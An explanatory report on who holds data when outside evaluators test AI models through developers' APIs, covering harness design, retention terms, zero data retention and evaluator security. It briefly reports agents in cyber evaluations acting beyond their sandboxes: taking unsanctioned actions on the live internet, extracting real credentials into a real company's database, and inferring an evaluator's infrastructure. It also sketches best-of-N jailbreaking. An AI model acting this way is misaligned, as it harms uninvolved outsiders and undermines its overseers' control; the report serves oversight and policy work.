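# Who Holds the Data When an AI Model Is Tested Through an API on an Outside Evaluator's Infrastructure

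## How an outside evaluation runs and what data it creates

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it tends to behave, under conditions the tester sets. The simplest evaluations are lists of questions with known answers. Agent evaluations give the model a task and some tools. For example, the model might get a command line on a simulated company network and instructions to find a secret piece of text, called the flag, on another machine. Security professionals call this exercise capture-the-flag.

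The developer, the company that built the model, usually runs many such tests itself and then asks outside organisations to run more. These evaluators include private companies such as the security firm Irregular, non-profits such as METR, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

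The model usually runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the evaluator rarely gets a copy. The evaluator reaches it through an API, which lets a program send text to the model and get an answer back. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement black-box access, in which evaluators can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but cannot look at its internals. The tasks, tools and target machines are on the evaluator's infrastructure, so a single test runs on two organisations' computers and both can end up with records of it.

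### One run, step by step

UK AISI's *Inspect*, the documentation for an open-source testing framework, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset pairs each prompt with a target, meaning the right answer or some guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer out of the model, and the scorer compares that answer with the target. In an agent evaluation the solver is a loop, and the program that runs the loop is the harness. A capture-the-flag run goes roughly like this:

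1. The harness starts the test environment, which is one or more isolated machines, and copies in the files for the task.
2. It sends a first request to the API with the instructions, the task and a list of the tools available.
3. The model, on the developer's servers, generates some reasoning and then a tool call, for example a command to list the files in a directory. The tool call is only text. Nothing has run yet.
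4. The harness reads the tool call, runs the command in the test environment and collects whatever comes back.
5. It adds that result to the conversation and sends the conversation to the API, and the model generates its next tool call.
6. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the run hits a limit. The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the flag.

OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for programmers, defines a turn as one model step, meaning one pass through the model, and distinguishes it from a single shell command. In one turn, a model can launch a script that contacts thousands of machines, but the API carries only the script and whatever it prints, so a record of API traffic may not show everything the script did.

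The harness normally stays outside the isolated machines. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect sends commands into the sandbox from outside. UK AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the same tools. OpenAI recommends a similar separation to keep login details and audit logs off any machine the model can access.

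The two parts also have separate network connections. The harness has to reach the API, while the target machines may need no internet access. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, another part of the Inspect documentation, explains that the configuration Inspect generates for Docker, a common tool for running isolated machines, turns off their network access. A custom configuration replaces the generated one, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so an evaluator who supplies a custom configuration has to add the setting again to keep the machines offline.

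There are many of these runs, and they can be long. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that a typical pre-release job involves thousands of simulations or more, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and mentions events that occurred hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic examined seven cybersecurity runs that each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### Who runs the harness

Everything the model reads or writes passes through the harness, so whoever runs it gets the transcript, which records the prompts, outputs, tool calls and tool results, plus the reasoning where the API returns it. Two set-ups are common.

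In one arrangement, the evaluator runs both the harness and the test environment. UK AISI did this in a July 2026 test in which some agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's own security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and later reviewed all 122 runs. OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, learned of the incident from UK AISI six days after the alert (OpenAI, 2026). A developer in this position has handled every request and answer, and may still have them, but it can't see the evaluator's machines.

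In the other set-up, the developer runs the harness and connects it to an environment that the evaluator built. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appears to describe such a case. Irregular built the environment, but Anthropic wrote the prompt, found the problem by searching transcripts it already held, and notified Irregular four days after the search began. Anthropic does not explicitly say who ran the harness, but the fact that it wrote the prompt and held the transcripts suggests that it did. An evaluator in this position can log the commands that arrive at its machines and the traffic that leaves them. It does not automatically get the prompt or the model's reasoning, which could help explain the commands.

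The choice between the two seems to depend more on what the parties agree than on technology. OpenAI describes Irregular as "running" the tests of OpenAI's models, and Irregular says the problems that several customers disclosed came from a single evaluation scenario. Irregular also concedes that evaluations "are structured differently" and wants clearer documentation of each set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) applies its rules for outside cyber testers wherever partners use "their own harnesses, sandboxes, or agents", which suggests that some partners supply more of these tools than others. A less common option is an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer's own systems.

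### The data and its holders

The table gives the usual pattern. Contracts can change any row of it.

| Data | Who normally holds it | Who normally cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | The evaluator that wrote them | The developer, until a run sends the task text through the API |
| Answer keys | Whoever runs the scorer, often the evaluator | The developer, if the evaluator does the scoring |
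| Prompts | Whoever runs the harness; the developer also receives them through the API | The evaluator, if the developer runs the harness |
| Model outputs and tool calls | The developer, and whoever runs the harness | The evaluator, if the developer runs the harness, apart from commands that reach its machines |
| Reasoning | The developer | The evaluator, unless the developer grants access |
| Tool results | Whoever runs the harness; the developer also receives them through the API | Neither side entirely, since the results come from the evaluator's machines |
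| Network logs | The evaluator | The developer |
| Machine images and saved disks | The evaluator | The developer |
| Scores | Whoever runs the scorer | The other side, until it gets a report |
| API keys | The developer issues them; whoever runs the harness uses them | The model, if the harness keeps them out of its reach |
| Passwords planted in the targets | The evaluator, and the developer once the model has read them | The developer, before that |
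| Incidental third-party data | Both sides, in transcripts, API traffic and disks | The people or organisations it belongs to |

Of these kinds of data, reasoning depends most on permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions that several evaluators received direct access to the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, which implies that others did not. An evaluator without that access could run the harness and hold the transcript but still be missing the reasoning from every turn.

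A successful run gives the developer the answer to that task. If the model finds the flag and prints it, the flag goes back to the API like any other tool result.

Incidental third-party data is data from people or organisations outside the test that a model collects during a run. There should be none, and there is none when the environment is sealed and its contents are invented. In the worst of the cases Anthropic disclosed, the model extracted real credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data.

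An evaluation can leave data on saved disks, which are easy to overlook. The toolkit that OpenAI describes can save a snapshot of a test machine's files and start a later session from it, so anything the model downloaded can remain in the snapshot after the run ends.

Other parties can also hold some of this data. According to the post *Extending Inspect Framework*, UK AISI's workflow includes a plug-in that tracks evaluation runs in Weights & Biases, a commercial service for logging experiments, and METR was testing the plug-in. Investigators also get copies or access. For example, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to a wide range of its transcripts. The developer's own archive can be enormous. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts, though these included training runs and much else besides outside evaluations.

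### How one record reaches the API 250 times

In the simplest kind of API, the server keeps no memory of the conversation between requests, so the harness sends the whole conversation again each time, with the newest result at the end.

Suppose that a run has 300 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text. The first request carries 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the last 600,000. The total is

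2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 300) = 2,000 × 45,150 = 90,300,000 tokens.

Only 600,000 of those tokens are distinct text. The other 89.7 million are repeats.

Suppose the command run after request 50 returns a customer's record from a database. The harness includes that record in request 51 and every later request through request 300, so the customer's details appear in 250 requests. If the developer logs each request in full, it has 250 copies from one run, in addition to the copy in the transcript and whatever remains on the evaluator's disks.

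Real systems depart from this count in three ways. Caching cuts the cost by letting the developer's servers reuse their earlier processing of repeated text, but the harness typically still sends everything, and the cached material stays on those servers for a while. Trimming shortens the conversation by dropping or summarising older turns, and OpenAI switches it on by default for its sandbox agents. The customer's record might then disappear after request 80, or its key details might survive in a summary. With server-side conversation state, the harness sends only what is new, so the record crosses the network once, but the developer has to store it for the conversation to continue.

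The model runs on the developer's servers and can act on a result only if the result is sent there. Any data the model reads in the evaluator's environment is therefore copied to the developer without anyone deciding to share it. Even zero data retention, a contractual setting under which the developer does not keep prompts and answers after processing them, affects only what happens after the data arrives.

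Network logs stay with the evaluator unless somebody hands them over, because the model chooses its next command without them. The same is true of a file that the model downloads but never prints. The developer may also receive only part of a command's output. UK AISI notes that Inspect's built-in sandboxes cap this output at 10 megabytes by default and keep only the end of anything longer. A developer's records can therefore show that a model fetched a database but contain only the end of it, while the full file is on the evaluator's disk.

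### Custody, and why each side keeps secrets

Four terms help keep track of these copies. Custody is actual possession of a copy, with the power to read, share or delete it. Data residency is the country or region where a holder stores or processes the data, together with any promise to keep it there. Retention is how long a holder keeps its copy, whether by habit, contract or law. Deletion is the removal of a copy, including any backups and snapshots, so that the holder can no longer recover it. These terms apply to each copy separately. For example, an evaluator in London can delete its transcript while the developer's copy of the same text remains in an American data centre for months.

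An evaluator can have sole custody of a transcript from a test it designed and still not be free to show it to anyone. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of its unreleased models and any work the evaluator created by using them. The evaluator also has to submit publications for written approval.

Developers want such terms partly because a transcript from an unreleased model shows competitors what is coming. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with somewhat deeper access could work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. They also note that an evaluator with several developers as clients might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think ordinary safeguards, such as non-disclosure agreements, limited accounts and audit trails, can probably handle most of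 these risks.

Evaluators have good reason not to publish their tests. If tasks and solutions get into a developer's training data, even by accident, later models may score well from memory, and the test no longer measures their ability. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, for example, used an "extensive internal set" of challenges. Evaluators also have infrastructure to protect. UK AISI found that an agent in one of its sandboxes could identify the institute's cloud provider and reconstruct a chronology of its research themes. Findings like these are sent to the API along with every other tool result.

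The evaluator is in the weaker position. It can withhold its answer keys, network logs and unused tasks, but to run a task it must send the text to the developer, the company it wants to keep that text from. It then depends on the developer's promises about storage and training. The developer, in turn, depends on how the evaluator handles the unreleased model's outputs. Irregular wants rules for sharing transcripts in place before an incident forces the two sides to improvise.

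## What the developer records and how long it keeps it

Unless an evaluator negotiates different terms, the developer handles its requests on the same terms as any other API customer's. Those terms let the developer keep several copies of the data, which expire at different times. OpenAI's guide for API customers divides these copies into two kinds: abuse monitoring logs, which help OpenAI catch misuse, and application state, which is whatever a feature has to save to work.

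### From the first request to the last copy

While the model processes a request, automated systems called classifiers check it for signs of misuse. The text has to be in the servers' memory for this, but nobody has to save it.

OpenAI may cache intermediate numbers that a model computes from a prompt. It encrypts these numbers, stores them on the machine that computed them and deletes them within 24 hours.

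The amount of application state depends on which endpoint (the address of a particular function in the API) the harness calls. OpenAI's older Chat Completions endpoint normally saves no text. The newer Responses endpoint stores each response for at least 30 days unless the harness turns storage off. OpenAI keeps conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs and data in its endpoint for running evaluations until the customer deletes them. An evaluator that used that endpoint could leave its test set on OpenAI's servers indefinitely.

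By default, OpenAI also creates a separate abuse log for every API feature, which can contain the prompts, the answers and the classifiers' results. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives similar terms for ordinary API use, with longer retention periods for anything Anthropic's classifiers flag.

| Data | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days in the abuse log | Up to 30 days |
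| Prompts and answers that suggest misuse | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm, with no stated limit | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier results | Up to 30 days in the abuse log, with the same exceptions | Up to 7 years if the content was flagged |
| Data the law requires the developer to keep | As long as the law requires | As long as the law requires |

The longer periods are likely to apply to the tests an evaluator most wants to protect. A capture-the-flag run is a simulated break-in, and a classifier may well mistake it for a real one. If Anthropic's classifiers flagged a run on 1 October 2026, the ordinary terms would let Anthropic keep the prompts and answers until October 2028 and the classifier scores until October 2033. It would delete an unflagged quiz from the same day by the end of October 2026.

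Neither company trains on this data by default. OpenAI has not used API data for training since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. If a contract permits it, however, Anthropic may anonymise a customer's data for research or statistics and keep it for longer. It also keeps data submitted with feedback and bug reports for five years, so it will hold any part of a test that an evaluator attaches to a bug report much longer than the rest.

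### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse log. To get it from OpenAI, a customer needs prior approval and must accept extra requirements and responsibility for its users' conduct. OpenAI's main text endpoints then don't store responses, even if the harness requests storage. Modified Abuse Monitoring, a lighter OpenAI setting, also keeps prompts and answers out of the log but leaves the storage features working.

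Some data is still stored when the setting is on. Endpoints that are ineligible for it, including those for files, batch jobs, saved conversations and evaluations, store data as before. The cache can still last up to 24 hours. If a harness asks OpenAI to process a long request in the background, OpenAI saves the response for roughly ten minutes so the harness can collect it. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. If the harness connects the model to another company's service through the API, that company's retention rules apply to the data it receives.

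The exclusion covers "customer content", but OpenAI lists classifier results separately, as metadata derived from that content. A record that a request looked like a cyberattack may therefore be kept longer than the request itself.

Zero data retention leaves a larger gap when the developer runs the harness, because the setting applies to the API and the harness saves its own transcript. If Anthropic's staff run a test inside an environment that Irregular built, the transcript is in Anthropic's research storage even if the API retains nothing. An evaluator that wants the developer to keep no record of its tasks needs a promise covering both the API data and the harness transcripts.

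### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

A pre-release test usually has its own contract, so ordinary customer terms don't settle what the developer records or how long it keeps it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether they log and retain outside evaluators' interactions with an unreleased model.

The Future of Life Institute published three companies' responses in July. OpenAI said zero data retention was available on request "if technically feasible", but that this was not always possible before release for some new models or products. It didn't explain why, though one plausible reason is that a new model may run on unfinished serving software. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep the relevant records. xAI had commissioned no outside testing,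 so the question did not apply to it.

The institute asked again for its winter edition. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, counts five participating companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives their positions:

- OpenAI again offered zero data retention on request, if technically feasible.
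- Google DeepMind said it neither logged nor retained inputs and outputs, although evaluators shared prompts and responses with it where the two sides had agreed to this.
- xAI, which had by then commissioned outside tests, said it neither logged nor retained them.
- Z.ai gave the same answer, a firmer one than in July.
- Anthropic did not pick an answer about logging that the institute could report. Its reply to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) pointed to its system cards and its Transparency Hub, a website on its safety practices. There the institute found a statement that external evaluations use API access with zero-data-retention settings.

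For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba the institute found no mention of outside testing at all.

These are the companies' own accounts. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai have identical wording because they ticked the same survey option. A company that ticks it can still obtain the tests. Google DeepMind may have logged nothing at the API, but after its evaluators finished, its own experts received "all analyses, raw data, and evaluation materials" and reviewed the model's outputs.

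OpenAI's position has stayed much the same, the legal background has changed more, and Anthropic has made the biggest change. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it gives outside evaluators zero data retention "where needed", which leaves open who decides when it is needed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it not to store or analyse inputs and outputs from outside test runs without the evaluators' express permission. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can choose other ways to comply with the EU's AI Act. However, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

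### The 30-day rule for Anthropic's strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs for these models to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Little changed for customers who already had ordinary retention. Customers with zero data retention had to turn retention on or stay with other models. When a customer uses the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the retained data stays in that company's cloud.

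Anthropic keeps API data from its covered models for "at least 30 days", according to its *Covered Models*. For other Claude models, 30 days is normally the maximum. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list of covered models on 9 November.

Anthropic argues that some misuse is invisible in a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each version alone might look like a clumsy question. State espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread across many sessions and accounts, and stolen login details are hard to notice without a record of how the account is normally used. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can read them, and a log they cannot alter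 records each access.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI, soon declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because the retention rule would have applied to its private questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the foundation would post results if it could test without handing the questions over. This is good evidence that the rule had no general exception for evaluators, but it doesn't rule out private terms for organisations such as METR or UK AISI. The zero-retention statement on Anthropic's Transparency Hub predates the rule.

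Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt it too, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention and announced a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. It accepted most of Anthropic's diagnosis. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also believes it needs some context over time to detect risks, but the two companies disagree about who has to hold that context.

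OpenAI's customer guide also sets limits on its promise. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, with advance written notice. Under one alternative, Private Retention, it stores content in encrypted logs that no human reviews unless the law requires it. Under the other, Safety Retention, which applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. An evaluator who probes a model for dangerous abilities could plausibly trigger Safety Retention.

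### Monitoring data that the customer stores

Private Safety Processing is based on the observation that requests can look harmless one at a time but dangerous together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of several requests that each resemble ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. To detect the pattern, a system has to keep earlier requests and compare them with later ones.

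In the zero-retention version, the earlier requests stay in storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's automated systems review related interactions together. If they find a problem, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. The customer can then investigate using its own records, and can send OpenAI the content if it wants to appeal. OpenAI also announced a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys the customer controls. By November 2026, OpenAI's customer guide listed the zero-retention version as an option with further technical requirements, and cited a technical white paper on the system.

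Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff handle them, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the data. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

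Accounts differ on how long customers will have to keep the data. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers can apply their own retention policies, but DeepLearning.AI, in its comparison, expects the 30-day period to remain. The system was still reaching customers in phases in November. In the meantime, Anthropic offers some customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models.

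Under both designs, a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't mean that the company's systems can't, as DeepLearning.AI's comparison points out. Software has to decrypt a conversation before it can scan it, and the developer wrote the software. Confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator can't look into, may offer a technical answer when combined with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues that these tools give stronger guarantees than policy alone. The talk also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems, and an update, for instance, changes the program that the customer had decided to trust.

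Both companies' announcements address businesses with confidential data, such as banks and hospitals, and don't suggest that either system was designed with evaluators in mind. Anthropic limits its temporary zero retention to customers' "own internal business applications", which does not seem to cover producing a benchmark score for publication. The request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, does not guarantee access and lets Anthropic decide who is eligible. Neither design excludes an evaluator who is also an eligible customer, but the evaluator would have to ask.

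It might be worth asking the developer to let the evaluator store the monitoring data itself. This would keep the evaluator's tasks away from the developer's staff, and the developer would still have automated monitoring. However, the alerts would be less useful than they are at a bank, because a security evaluator's simulated attacks would routinely trigger alerts about cyberattacks. If OpenAI received only a category and a severity, it probably couldn't tell whether a model was attacking its assigned target or a real company.

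### How a log can spoil a test

A developer that logs a test has its questions and can often work out the answers without the key. The log can contaminate a later model only if someone uses it for training, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say they won't do without permission. A developer could still do so by mistake, or because the contract allows more than the evaluator noticed. An engineer who reads the unpublished tasks could also write training exercises that resemble them without copying a word, and no search for duplicates would find the link.

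In its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it reports leading scores only on non-public tasks, to reduce overfitting and contamination. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires a zero data retention agreement from every company whose models the foundation tests. Even so, the foundation calls these tasks "semi-private", because it sends them to outside APIs and accepts that some may leak over time. It keeps a separate set for its competition, which only a few trusted parties can access. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, which limits the damage from any leak.

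The foundation compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks to detect leaks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so a model may do better on them than on the semi-private ones. If that gap shrinks over the years, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

This check is weaker than it sounds. A model that has learned to solve the puzzles would also show a small gap, and the foundation accepts outside submissions only if the two scores are close. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version, it expects them to be within three percentage points, which leaves little gap for a leak to shrink. In ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap. Comparing scores can give reason to suspect a leak, but it can't replace a promise not to keep the data.

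### What the developer loses without a log

Under zero retention, the developer can't use its own records to investigate an incident. Suppose an evaluator runs the harness and the model breaks into a real company's database. The developer's servers processed every command, but a day or so later the developer has nothing to search. It can't establish what its model did or check last week's runs for the same behaviour. Only the evaluator has a transcript, and the evaluator's own faulty network settings may have let the model out. If the evaluator doesn't notice the break-in, or deletes the files in a routine clean-up, the developer has no copy of its own to check.

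Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. Gogia says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. The customer-side designs share this limit, because the record they preserve belongs to the evaluator and gives the developer no independent check on the evaluator's account.

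Logs also help with security, because a developer can spot a stolen API key more easily when it has past use to compare against. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators get models without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so a thief who stole one of those evaluators' keys would have a more dangerous tool than an ordinary customer's key provides.

Besides spoiling tests, logs can undermine an evaluator's independence, because a developer that can read the evaluator's methods before release can prepare for them. Logs also create more copies of any real company's data that a model picks up by accident. Stored logs can leak, and a court can demand them. In one case, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

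A fixed 30-day period is a crude compromise between these concerns. It would have been long enough in UK AISI's July case, where OpenAI heard about the problem within a week, but it is too short for an incident that nobody notices for two months. It is also far more time than anyone needs to copy a leaked test.

Whether the developer should keep its own record seems to depend on the kind of test. ARC's first two sets of puzzles give the model no tools or internet access, so the model cannot attack anyone, and a log of its answers would add little to an investigation. The puzzles also lose their value if they leak, so zero retention is clearly the better choice for them. When a test gives an agent a command line and a possible route to the internet, the tasks are also worth protecting, but any harm from an undetected escape would fall on outsiders who never agreed to take part. For those tests,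 a second record, preferably one that the developer's staff can open only after an incident, is worth some risk of a leak. If the developer keeps nothing, any investigation depends on how well the evaluator stores and protects its own copy.

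## What the evaluator holds and how it protects it

An evaluator that runs its own harness holds transcripts, API keys, network logs, machine images and saved disks, and some evaluators also receive confidential documents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and "extensive other non-public data". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions compute and training details as too commercially sensitive to publish.

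The developer can't inspect the evaluator's logs, machine images or disks. It also can't see who has opened a transcript, whether someone pasted part of it into a chat message, or how many backups there are.

The evaluator's security matters more for transcripts than for API keys. Anyone who uses a stolen key has to send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer may notice and cancel the key. Copying a transcript from the evaluator's storage involves no contact with the developer, who can't detect the copying or undo it and will probably hear about it only from the evaluator or from whoever publishes the leak.

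### METR's security measures

METR has published a description of its security, current as of 17 February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", with details of unreleased models at the restricted end. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers. They also work in a secret copy of METR's agent and analysis code, presumably because changes made for a particular model could reveal the model.

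Much of the policy is about careless disclosure. METR warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, rooms with poor soundproofing, and bets on public prediction markets. It also tells them not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model. If an employee denied having access to three of four rumoured models and declined to comment on the fourth, a listener could guess that METR had access to that one. New staff practise with mock questioning, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

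The technical measures cover access, devices and monitoring:

- **Access.** A researcher has to log in to METR's private network to reach its internal systems, and an internal proxy then checks the authorisation of every request to a model. The evaluation platform shows researchers only the transcripts of models they are cleared for. Logins rely on FIDO2, a standard that uses cryptographic keys and resists fake login pages, and most services accept only preapproved devices.
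- **Devices.** METR manages its computers centrally, forces updates, and allows only approved programs and browser extensions. It encrypts certain sensitive documents so that only authorised devices can open them.
- **Monitoring.** Most platforms send their logs to a central system that looks for hijacked accounts, unauthorised access to data and odd behaviour on devices. Software asks staff to confirm new logins and escalates any alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours. An intruder could copy a large archive in much less time than that, so a lot depends on how quickly someone looks at the first alert.

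METR also commits to security tests and audits at least once a year. The description does not cover how long METR keeps transcripts or how it deletes them.

METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the platform on which METR runs its evaluations. SOC 2 is an American auditing scheme for organisations that handle other people's data. A Type 1 audit checks whether the security controls were well designed on one date, in this case 1 August 2025, but not whether staff followed them in the months afterwards. The auditor, Insight Assurance, examined only the scheme's security category, not its separate category for confidentiality.

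In that report, METR lists "short data retention" among the methods it has used to protect its partners' information, including the performance or existence of unreleased models, but it doesn't specify how long it keeps the data. METR says it keeps anti-malware logs for at least a year. It also has formal procedures for retention and disposal, but the report doesn't include their terms.

Another control requires METR to purge confidential customer data when a customer leaves the service. That rule fits a software subscription better than an evaluator. If METR tested one developer's models in March, July and November, the developer wouldn't have left, so this rule alone wouldn't require METR to delete the March transcripts in November. METR also obtains a certificate for every storage device it destroys, but its production data is on rented Amazon servers, and Amazon is responsible for destroying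 those disks.

Keeping data for only a short time limits what a thief could take, but METR, like a developer, may then lack the records it needs to investigate an old incident.

### What other evaluators publish

UK AISI's report on its July 2026 incident describes its monitoring in operation. METR's two documents are weaker evidence because they describe only how METR's measures are meant to work.

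According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart wants evaluators to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method. The Canadian institute would still withhold sensitive material, such as cyber and weapons-related datasets, to prevent misuse and keep test questions out of training data. This advice concerns public disclosure and does not cover how long an evaluator should store the withheld material or who should be able to read it.

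The transcript-sharing rules that Irregular wants would help two parties exchange records after an incident, but they wouldn't cover when Irregular deletes its copy. The contract for each test is more likely to specify that, but developers and evaluators rarely publish those contracts in full.

Shared definitions would make evaluators easier to compare, since "short data retention" could mean a week or a year. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) has proposed a shared governance framework for outside access to AI models that includes common language and tiers of access. Google supported RUSI's paper.

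### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published a shared standard for evaluators' working conditions, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce among the forum's founding members and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.

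According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. It must also control the scope and methods of its evaluation and how the results are presented, and it must be open about its methods.

These conditions protect the evaluator's freedom to do the work but do little to protect the developer's data. An evaluator could meet every condition in that summary and still leave transcripts on an unencrypted disk, so a developer would want separate contract terms on storage, access and deletion.

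Control over how results are presented can also conflict with confidentiality. For its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers would know when important evidence was missing.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks for narrower non-disclosure agreements and a redaction process with a time limit, restricted to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. More than 100 people signed it in September. Anthropic's right to redact was broader because it covered non-public facts, many of which are harmless. The letter is about evaluators who work inside a developer's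 systems, but the same limits would make sense for tests through an API. They would not reduce what the evaluator has to protect, because a redaction changes only the published version.

### The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic had shared the model with a limited set of companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks.

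Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* adds that a spokesperson said the breach affected no Anthropic systems and stayed within the vendor's environment.

That was only partly reassuring, because the group could use the model without getting into Anthropic's own systems, and using it is most of what an intruder would want from a restricted model. It is unclear from the reports whether the group also saw stored transcripts or other customers' data.

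The case shows that a developer can secure its own systems and still lose control of a model through a vendor's systems. None of these reports describes the vendor as an evaluator, so the case is not evidence that evaluators are careless. But evaluators have the same kind of access, sometimes to models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says the Claude models in the 2026 evaluation incidents lacked those safeguards.

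Some simple arithmetic shows how the risk grows. Suppose every organisation with access has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and that the break-ins are independent. With one organisation, the chance of at least one break-in is 2%. With ten, it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The 2% figure is invented, and real break-ins aren't independent, because many organisations share suppliers. One weak supplier could expose several of them at once.

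### The companies behind an evaluator

An evaluator rarely owns all the systems that hold its data. METR names 12 outside suppliers of software and services in its audit report, and the table lists those most likely to matter for custody. The last column is an inference from what each service does.

| Supplier | What METR uses it for | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Hosting, storage and databases | Transcripts, run records and machine images |
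| Datadog | Monitoring and alerts | Usernames, times and network addresses |
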